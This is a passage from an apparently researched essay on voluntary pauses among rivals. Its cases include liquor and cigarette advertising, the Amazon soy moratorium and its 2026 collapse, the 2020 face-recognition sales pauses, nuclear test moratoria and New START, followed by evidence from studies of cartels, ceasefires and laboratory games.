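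Distillers who wanted airtime still had to find stations that would sell it. President Clinton and the Republican leader of the Senate both condemned the vote, and ABC, CBS and Fox refused to carry the advertisements. Robert Johnson, the head of BET, a cable company that accepted them, suspected that the networks were trying not to annoy the FCC's chairman, who was then deciding whether to charge them for new digital channels. By April 1998 Seagram's advertisements had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998), but not on the national broadcast networks. NBC took a Smirnoff advertisement in December 2001, but three months later it dropped its plan to run liquor advertisements under threat of congressional hearings, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC halts liquor ad plan* describes. NBC's New York station was accepting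 liquor advertisements by 2007.

The broadcasters therefore held out for years longer than the distillers, even though they had had no joint rule since the NAB abandoned its code in the early 1980s. Most stations kept refusing liquor ads out of caution and habit, and many wrongly believed that the government prohibited them. Broadcast Law Blog suggests the restraint faded partly because new sales managers had never heard of the code.

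### Asking permission to stop

The NAB had dropped its code because the US Department of Justice objected to it under antitrust law. The department was concerned about rules such as the suggested limits on the number of commercials. It had no particular complaint about the liquor rule, but the NAB dropped it along with the rest of the code.

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. An agreement between rivals to produce less makes their goods scarcer and more expensive, and American courts normally condemn it without considering motives. Good motives are a weak defence for other kinds of agreement too. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and rejected the argument that cheap engineering endangers the public. European Union law is somewhat more flexible and can exempt an agreement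 if consumers get a fair share of the benefits. In both places, rivals who separately reach the same decision are usually safe, even if they are watching each other.

Regulators have reasons to be strict when competitors agree to hold back. Distillers who all promise not to advertise on television also save a lot of money on commercials, and companies that want higher prices can nearly always cite some public benefit.

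In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the cigarette makers were willing to stop advertising on radio and television together by September 1970. He asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they could agree to do it. The companies were spending more than $200 million a year on these advertisements, but the advertisements had begun to work against them. In 1967 the FCC had ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give significant time to the case against smoking, and stations were now airing many anti-smoking messages for free.

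Any company could legally have stopped alone, but it would have lost customers to the others and still faced the anti-smoking messages, which would have continued as long as anyone advertised. Congress banned the advertisements outright instead of permitting the companies to agree to stop. The ban took effect on 2 January 1971, which let the companies advertise during the New Year's Day football games. It gave the manufacturers what they had wanted from an agreement, without the risk of a lawsuit or the need to trust each other. The free anti-smoking messages mostly disappeared too, and cigarette consumption per adult, which had been falling, rose again for a few years.

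### Soy from cleared forest

In 2006 a Greenpeace campaign linked soy to the destruction of the Amazon, and the companies that traded the soy faced boycotts. They agreed to stop buying or financing soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that these traders bought about 90 per cent of the region's soy. The traders meant the moratorium to be temporary and renewed it for short periods until 2016, when they made it indefinite. The final version excluded soy from land cleared after July 2008.

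The traders used satellite images to check compliance. They compared images from different years to find where forest had disappeared, then used images from the growing season to see whether anyone had planted soy there. They refused to buy from farms that had, and auditors checked the traders' purchases. One monitoring system covered the whole industry, so no company had to pay for its own or wonder whether its rivals were using a laxer one. Satellites cannot detect fraud in the sale itself, so a farmer could still try to sell forbidden soy as a neighbour's.

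Before the moratorium, nearly a third of new soy fields in the Amazon came directly from forest. Afterwards the share fell almost to zero, even though the area under soy more than tripled. Farmers could plant on the 9.7 to 15 million hectares of suitable land that had already been cleared before the cut-off date. The traders therefore gave up much less than a fishing fleet that stays in port, because they could keep buying more soy every year while refusing some of it, and they kept customers who might otherwise have boycotted them.

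How much forest the moratorium saved is harder to measure, because the Brazilian government was tightening its own rules at about the same time. *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that deforestation fell by 69 per cent in the monitored municipalities between 2009 and 2022, but that figure includes the effect of government policy. In 2020 Heilmayr and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, using places where the government's policies applied but the moratorium did not as a comparison. They estimated that the moratorium had saved 18,000 square kilometres of forest in its first decade, an area bigger than Connecticut, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Success in the Amazon*. That amounts to 35 per cent less deforestation in the areas where soy was likely to expand.

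Other researchers think some of the clearing moved elsewhere, especially to the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the Amazon. Heilmayr's team found little sign of this, while Rausch and colleagues accept that some may have moved. A more critical study, by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation, concludes that the moratorium did not reduce deforestation in the Amazon at all. A farm lobby used that study in the Supreme Court, and experts interviewed by Repórter Brasil (2026) found faults in its method.

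Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Staff of Greenpeace and WWF, which took part in the same court case, helped write the 2026 *Science* analysis, and two of its authors also worked on the 2020 estimate. Even so, the fall in direct clearing for soy is large and hard to explain without the moratorium. The figure of 18,000 square kilometres is less certain, because it depends on how much clearing would otherwise have happened and how much moved to the Cerrado.

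### How the soy moratorium ended

The moratorium burdened farmers more than traders. Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon forest clear up to 20 per cent of a property, but the traders would not buy soy grown on recently cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Rausch and colleagues argue that the cost to farmers was small. They found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium's area, and estimated that it kept only about 739,000 hectares of legally cleared, suitable land out of the soy market. Still, a farmer who owned some of that land could object that a group of foreign and Brazilian companies had overruled Brazilian law.

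In 2024 the farmers' allies won a law in Mato Grosso, the biggest soy-growing state, against companies whose purchasing policies went further than environmental law required. According to the challengers' summary in STF's *ADI 7774 MC / MT* (2025), an order of Brazil's Supreme Court, the law denies such companies tax incentives and grants of public land. The court at first suspended the law, then let the tax provision take effect from 1 January 2026. STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025) records the reasoning of Flávio Dino, the judge in charge of the case, that a state need not give new tax benefits to companies that demand what the law does not.

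The second attack came through competition law. According to Brasil de Fato (2026), the agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, which in 2025 ordered a temporary suspension of the moratorium and exposed the companies to possible fines. CADE was investigating whether the traders had acted as a cartel. The companies did share a list of farms and refuse to buy from them, which resembles how a buyers' cartel puts pressure on suppliers. But a buyers' cartel normally pushes prices down, and the lack of any visible price effect suggests that these traders did not. *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium* (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026) criticises CADE for calling the pact "anticompetitive" and overlooking its benefits to society.

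CADE's suspension and the tax rule were both due to begin on 1 January 2026. In November 2025, the Supreme Court halted every court and administrative case about the moratorium (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025). At the start of 2026, the companies therefore faced the loss of their tax breaks but no immediate penalty from CADE, though CADE's case could have resumed.

That month ABIOVE, the trade association whose members include Cargill, Bunge, ADM, Louis Dreyfus and COFCO, announced that it was withdrawing. Amaggi and Glencore, which it did not represent, left too. ABIOVE said that individual companies could stay in and give up the tax benefits, but Mongabay (2026) reported that by July 2026 the moratorium's website listed no companies.

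This could happen without any trader cheating because the state had changed the payoffs. Each company now lost money by staying, and a company that stayed alone would have paid taxes that its competitors did not. Satellites and audits could catch a trader that broke the rules, but they could not make following the rules worthwhile. Foreign customers might have made it worthwhile, as they had in 2006. The US trade representative cited the Mato Grosso law in support of a 25 per cent tariff on Brazil in June 2026, after the traders had already left.

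The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium as constitutional on 12 August 2026 and ended the cases against it, including CADE's, but it also let Mato Grosso and Rondônia continue denying benefits to companies that join such pacts. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*, quotes Dino's view that a private company may buy soy from whomever it likes. That is a good argument for a company acting alone, but a weaker one on the competition authority's question of whether companies may decide together whom to refuse. Three judges thought CADE should have been left to settle the matter.

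The traders can therefore have a moratorium if they are willing to pay for it, but they have shown no sign of wanting one. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling, but Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*, noticed that it referred to the moratorium in the past tense. The Mato Grosso growers' association promised to fight any attempt to recreate it. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026), in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, still described the pact as abandoned.

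Nobody yet knows how the moratorium's end will affect the forest. Based on the moratorium's past effect, Rausch and colleagues expect another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take 670,000. But in August 2026 deforestation was at its lowest in a decade, and most of the companies that left still have public commitments to reduce deforestation in their own supply chains.

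### Face recognition and the police

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their pauses within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests that followed a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. Civil rights groups had been campaigning against police use of face recognition for years, partly because some of the software made many more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men.

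| Company | What it promised in June 2020 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | To stop offering general-purpose face recognition software to anyone | In 2023 it emerged that IBM had a contract with the British government for a biometric system that would include face matching. IBM said this did not break its promise. |
| Amazon | To bar police from using its Rekognition software for one year | In May 2021 it extended the ban until further notice. |
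| Microsoft | Not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law regulated it | It kept the ban, and in 2024 added a similar one to the terms of its OpenAI-based service. |

Under Amazon's pause, police departments may not use face comparison in criminal investigations, but they may still use it to look for missing people. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project to use Rekognition to search images and video for such things as weapons and nudity. It is not clear that a ban on comparing faces covers this use.

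Each of the three companies set its own terms and did not make its promise depend on the others, so a competition authority would have had little to investigate. They also gave up little. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to US police departments at the time, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Amazon and Microsoft said they wanted Congress to regulate the technology, but Congress passed no such law in the next five years, although some states and cities restricted police use.

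Police departments could easily buy from other companies, and most already did, so the pause by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft would have made little difference to them. Clearview AI, NEC, Idemia and several smaller firms specialised in this market and did not join the pause. Clearview, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, said in 2023 that US police had used it for nearly a million searches.

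Rausch and colleagues fear something similar in the Amazon if separate company promises replace the moratorium. Farmers who hadn't recently cleared forest would sell to strict buyers, the rest would sell to less strict ones, and the incentive to clear forest would be much the same as before.

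## How long have rival states halted weapons tests without a treaty?

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each stopped nuclear tests on its own terms, much as technology companies did when they stopped selling face recognition to American police in 2020. The testing halt lasted 34 months. The national halts that began in the early 1990s have lasted more than thirty years, although the treaty that would ban all nuclear tests has never come into force.

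### Three announcements in 1958

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested most of their weapons in the open air, and people worldwide feared the fallout, the radioactive dust that came down afterwards. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 such tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping. The timing suited the Soviets, who had just finished a series of tests when the Americans were about to begin one. The United States and Britain kept testing, but under growing pressure to respond.

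President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could police a halt. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that this was largely possible. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). Britain made a similar offer. It wanted American information on weapons design, which Eisenhower agreed to supply, partly to make sure Britain joined.

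The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to open talks on 31 October but not to a moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), an official American history. All three countries hurried to finish their tests before the talks began, but the Soviet Union carried on, with its last test on 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower said that the continued Soviet testing released the United States from its offer, but that it would still hold off for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). If the United States had followed strict tit for tat, it would have tested again, and the pause might have collapsed within its first two weeks.

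### What each side could detect

The scientists at Geneva had designed a network of 170 monitoring posts, which they thought would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Nobody built the network, so during the pause each side relied on its own instruments and spies, which were good enough to detect tests in the open air. The Americans had detected the Soviet explosions of early November 1958 within days.

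Underground explosions were harder to identify because they look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The experts had based their estimates largely on a single underground test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. After more American tests in October 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that identifying underground explosions would be much harder than the experts had thought. When the Americans announced this in January 1959, the Soviet negotiators called it a diversion. The Soviets were right to doubt the new figures, because the analysts had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

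Edward Teller, who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, argued that a country could cheat by muffling an underground explosion. Ogle records that early in 1961 a government panel agreed that a country could hide tests underground or at very high altitude if it took enough trouble. Some members of Congress suspected that the Soviet Union was already doing so. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said there was no convincing evidence of it. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 shows none between November 1958 and September 1961.

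### Free to resume

Eisenhower extended the American halt to the end of 1959 and then let the promise lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would announce any resumption first. He also said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Scientists at Los Alamos later carried out dozens of tiny nuclear experiments that the government did not count as tests, each releasing less energy than a pound of high explosive.

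From January 1960, the Americans promised only to give notice before resuming tests. The Soviet government had promised in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did so first. France, a Western power that had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960, but the Soviet Union did not respond with a test. In the spring of 1960 the three negotiating powers came close to a treaty that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would have covered. They lost that chance after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory on 1 May.

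Each side had reason to let the other break the pause. People everywhere had welcomed it with relief, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put it, so whoever tested first would take the blame. American generals and weapons scientists were pressing the new president, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing, and a Gallup poll in July 1961 found Americans in favour of resuming by more than two to one. US intelligence analysts thought that Soviet leaders that spring expected the Americans to test first, which would free them to follow.

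Soviet diplomats also complained that France was testing on behalf of its allies. France exploded its fourth bomb on 25 April 1961, and on 15 May the Soviet Union threatened to resume testing if France continued. France had not tested again by September, as an American negotiator pointed out in a document in the Marshall Islands nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. So the French tests look more like an excuse than a cause. Khrushchev was also confronting the West over Berlin and wanted to look tough.

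### Forty-five explosions in 65 days

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. The first explosion came 49 hours later, Time reported. American officials had learned of the announcement through intelligence channels shortly before it was broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, but they had time only to draft a reply. By Ogle's count, the Soviets then set off 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above one megaton (a million tons of TNT). The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion.

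Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought the Soviet test series of 1961 had taken at least a year to prepare. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from the first week of the series, says that work on the test sites had been under way "for many months". But it calls this work "contingent" and dates the decision to use the sites to late July. Soviet designers had also gone almost three years without a test, so untested designs would have accumulated even if nobody had meant to deceive the Americans.

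Later Russian accounts show that some of the work was quick. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein 2021) describes how Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. They designed and built the 50-megaton bomb in about four months, using a casing left over from a 1956 project. At the end of July, Khrushchev told an American envoy, John McCloy, that his scientists wanted to test but that he had so far put off deciding, though he had evidently decided at least two weeks earlier.

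Some American officials told Kennedy that the Soviets had been planning atmospheric tests from the start of the pause. Their letter, which is in the ICAAD archive, argued for American atmospheric tests, so it isn't a neutral source. The Americans had been preparing too. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy reports that he had ordered preparations for a small series as early as February 1960 and a larger one by the middle of that year. In the summer of 1961, officials drew up a list of underground tests and tried to keep the press from noticing.

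No state had promised not to prepare for tests, so these preparations did not break the pause. The Soviet Union prepared more thoroughly. The United States had dismantled most of its equipment in the Pacific and disbanded the task force that ran tests there two months before the Soviets resumed. The Americans tested underground in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion. The Soviets could estimate that delay in advance, which made breaking the pause more attractive.

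It is less clear what the Soviets gained from their tests. In a 1962 broadcast address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, Kennedy told Americans that the tests had not produced nuclear superiority but had yielded a mass of data for the next series. He also ruled out another moratorium without inspection, even if the United States stayed ready to test, as some people had suggested. He said that good scientists would not spend years preparing an experiment that might never happen. Any open society would face the same problem if its rival could order its scientists to wait.

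### The partial ban and Osgood's theory

On 3 September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere without inspections, since each side could detect such tests itself. Khrushchev refused. The United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Negotiators spent those years arguing about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Americans came down from 20 visits to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have taken five or six. The Soviets offered two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak his country was. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground tests while talks continued, but the talks stalled again. When he announced the postponement, he repeated that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium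 (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had meanwhile proposed a way around such stalemates in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A state should announce a small conciliatory step, carry it out on schedule whatever its rival does, and invite the rival to reply with a step of its own choosing. No step should leave the state unable to defend itself. If the rival replies, the next step can be bigger. If it does not, the state should try a few more steps before giving up, and if the rival takes advantage, the state should retaliate only enough to restore the balance. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. It is more patient than tit for tat, so it is better suited to rivals who would both hold back if they trusted each other than to a rival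 intent on winning.

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and Soviet stations largely stopped jamming American broadcasts. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a "hot line" between their capitals, and on 2 July Khrushchev offered to ban all tests except underground ones. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to that effect on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 October. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it broadly supported a theory like Osgood's.

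The effect of Kennedy's speech is hard to separate from other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders in October 1962. Burr and Montford describe secret messages between them before the speech, and the Americans had already proposed a partial ban three times. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China, which wanted to test a bomb of its own. Kennedy had given up little, since neither side had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962 and both could go on testing underground. The speech probably helped Khrushchev accept terms he had previously refused, which is a smaller achievement than starting a pause from nothing.

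The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty benefited public health but did not end the arms race. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, and China did so until 1980. The nuclear powers that signed moved their tests underground and tested there routinely.

### A halt that the other side did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev tried something close to Osgood's method in 1985. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. President Reagan's administration refused, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and that it could not verify a ban. Many American officials also remembered that the Soviet Union had ended the previous moratorium by resuming tests in 1961.

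Gorbachev renewed the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That answered part of the objection about verification, but the administration wanted to keep testing even if it could verify a ban. The United States exploded more than twenty weapons during the Soviet halt, which lasted almost 19 months and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

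Gorbachev won over some Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests, though it dropped the demand before he met Reagan in Reykjavik that October. But the Reagan administration preferred to keep testing, which made this a case of what Oye calls Deadlock, and a one-sided halt could do little to change that preference.

### The halts since 1990

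American preferences on testing changed once the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a one-year halt a year later. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months and allowed only a few after that. President Bush signed it reluctantly. The law made the halt compulsory at home, although no other country could enforce it. It also stopped British tests, because Britain tested its weapons in Nevada.

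| State | Last known nuclear test | Position on the 1996 comprehensive treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 24 October 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| France | 27 January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 29 July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 13 May 1998 | Not signed |
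| Pakistan | 30 May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 3 September 2017 | Not signed |

Israel, one of the nine nuclear-armed states, has never acknowledged a test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot come into force until 44 named countries, including all nine nuclear-armed states, have ratified it.

These halts have continued despite breaches far worse than the Soviet tests of November 1958. China kept testing until 1996. France resumed testing in 1995 and carried out six tests in the Pacific despite protests and boycotts. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The 1992 law allowed the United States to test again if any other state tested after September 1996. India's tests therefore removed the legal barrier, but the United States did not resume testing.

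The rival states had less to gain from testing than in 1961. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests, and it now checks its weapons with computer simulations and with experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. Specialists whom Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts* agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and catch up on what the Americans already knew. A country with a long lead in testing keeps that lead if everyone stops. China, with fewer than fifty tests, has more to learn from resuming, and Russia has newer weapons that it has never tested with a full explosion.

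Monitoring has improved as well. Burr and Montford wrote in 2003 that instruments could very probably detect any test above one kiloton. The treaty's organisation has built most of its worldwide monitoring network, even though the treaty is not in force. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than a kiloton. A country could still hide a much smaller test, but would learn less from it.

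### Short-range weapons and satellites

The reciprocal withdrawals of 1991 come closer to Osgood's plan than anything Kennedy did. On 27 September President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar promises and added the one-year halt to testing. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992.

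Thousands of American and Soviet nuclear weapons left service without a treaty or inspections, and the United States finished its withdrawals by the middle of 1992. But both governments already had strong reasons to act. Senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and neither government wanted small nuclear weapons scattered around a country that was falling apart. The American nuclear shells had been meant for fighting in Germany, which had reunited and no longer had Soviet allies on its soil. The lack of inspections left a lasting dispute. American officials have said for years that Russia kept weapons it had promised to destroy, and Russia has never published the figures that would settle the question.

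In November 2021 Russia tested a missile by destroying an old Soviet satellite, which left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than thirty other countries later did the same. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has made the pledge. China, India and Russia have not.

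The United States gave up little when it pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had already hit satellites in 1985 and 2008, and it can still practise by aiming at a point in empty space. None of the four countries that have destroyed satellites in tests (the United States, Russia, China and India) is known to have destroyed another since Russia's test in 2021. Debris threatens everyone's satellites, including those of the country that created it, so states may refrain from these tests even without promising to.

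### Testing and New START in late 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump told the Pentagon to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other states. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests American warheads, and that statements by the vice president and the defence secretary left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

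No country is known to have exploded a nuclear weapon since then. The US National Nuclear Security Administration set off a large explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used chemical explosives to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion imitated a muffled nuclear test, like those American officials accuse China of conducting in secret. Teller had raised the possibility of secret muffled tests in 1958. If the accusation is true, the halt has already failed at very small yields, and other countries will struggle to prove it.

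A second pause began on 5 February 2026, when New START expired. The treaty had limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

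The talks did not follow. In August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China, and quoted a source saying there was no dialogue at all. A Russian envoy blamed an American wish to keep the ability to expand quickly, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Putin's spokesman said in September that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reported that in November Russia and its allies formally expressed regret that nobody had carried out Putin's proposal.

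Russia still says it will observe the limits as long as the United States does, but the United States has never formally answered, according to Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*. Both countries are nevertheless under the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When they last exchanged figures, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. Lewis proposes that they and China, which he estimates has about 492, each pledge to stay at or below 700 while the others do. None of them would have to scrap any missiles or bombers, and the totals could be counted by satellite.

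The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised only a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The United States has also been asking China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). China's growing arsenal is the main threat to the old limits, because it gives the United States a reason to expand its own and Russia a reason to follow.

It is harder to establish whether Washington and Moscow still observe the limit on warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Either country could load more warheads onto its existing missiles without changing the number of silos and submarines visible in satellite photographs.

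## What separates the pauses that lasted from those that collapsed?

The same three states took part in the nuclear testing halt of 1958, which collapsed within three years, and in the halts of the 1990s, which still continue. But the two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Researchers have larger samples for three related kinds of restraint: price-fixing cartels, ceasefires and laboratory games.

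### Cartels

A cartel is a pause in price competition. Each member could gain by undercutting the others, and no court will enforce an illegal agreement, so the members have to sustain it themselves. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less.

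Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how various features affected a cartel's risk of breaking up in a given year. They separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that died a "natural death", for instance because a member defected. The number of members had no measurable effect on the risk of natural death. Neither did monitoring, but 80 per cent of the cartels exchanged sales or price data, which left few unmonitored ones for comparison.

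Cartels were less likely to fall apart if they had agreed in advance how a member that sold more than its share would compensate the others, as a third of them had. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that finished the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others. The 19 per cent of cartels that punished a member were more likely to fall apart, but punishment may not have caused those breakups, since cartels whose members quarrel are likely both to punish and to collapse.

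A cartel was also more likely to fall apart if a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. This fits the theory of the discount factor, because a firm close to bankruptcy cannot wait for next year's profits. Ordinary short-term interest rates had no measurable effect on these 81 cartels. But Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), which covers more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States, found more breakups when real interest rates were high.

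The authorities ended almost 80 per cent of the 81 cartels, sometimes after a member had confessed in return for leniency. Only six broke up mainly because of cheating. An earlier survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), looked at fifty cartel episodes in nineteen industries. New competitors ended just over a third of them, failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In other samples in the survey, cheating and disagreement together accounted for between 24 and 59 per cent of endings, so cheating matters, but less than the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma would suggest.

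Like spontaneous pauses, cartels have no outside enforcer. But cartel members earn more money by holding back, while a laboratory or government that pauses may gain only safety. Members of all 81 cartels also met face to face, which most opposing battalions could not. The findings about what breaks cartels up therefore apply better to spontaneous pauses than the cartels' average duration of eight years does.

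### Ceasefires

Ceasefires fail much more often. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, or about twenty per conflict. Some were local or meant to be short. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan, 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 relapsed into violence after peace returned.

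*The Logic of Ceasefires in Civil War*, by Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher, compares three classes of written ceasefire. The simplest is a bare promise to stop fighting. A preliminary ceasefire adds some way of checking compliance, and a definitive one adds terms for disarming or demobilising fighters and settling the dispute. *Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher, 2021) counts a ceasefire as over after a single battle death. By that measure, almost 70 per cent of the bare promises had ended within three months, compared with 50 per cent of the preliminary ceasefires and 30 per cent of the definitive ones.

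Of the 190 ceasefires in Sticher's main sample, 147 ended. Only 73 of those collapsed into renewed fighting, and the parties replaced the other 74 with new ceasefires. The risk of a ceasefire ending rose by roughly 40 per cent with each additional pair of warring parties in the conflict, whereas the number of members in a cartel made no difference.

Monitoring has a mixed record. Preliminary ceasefires outlast bare promises, but definitive ceasefires that included monitoring ended sooner than those that didn't. Sticher suspects that negotiators include monitoring when they expect trouble, in which case the monitored ceasefires were already more likely to fail.

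The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna faced the same difficulty in studying wars between states. In 1948 one Arab-Israeli ceasefire failed within three months and the next held for years, as Fortna (2003) notes in *Scraps of Paper?*. Perhaps strong agreements only seem to work because states sign them when peace is easy. Fortna, in *Peace Time*, finds the reverse, that states usually put more effort into agreements where peace is hardest to keep. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, commissions for settling disputes and guarantees from outside powers still made another war less likely. After civil wars, too, peace lasts longer with peacekeepers present, according to Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*

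Ceasefires that rest on a bare promise are the most like spontaneous pauses, and they fail most often. But warring parties have less reason to trust each other than rival biologists or fishing companies do, so these failure rates probably overstate how often most pauses fail. The ceasefire studies are more useful as evidence of how adding terms to a promise affects whether it lasts.

### Strangers in a laboratory

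Experimenters can vary the payoffs and the chance of another round separately. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled results from many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. Players held back more often when the discount factor δ was high enough for restraint to be stable, but just above that threshold many still defected. Restraint became common only when it was worthwhile even for a player who was unsure what the other would do.

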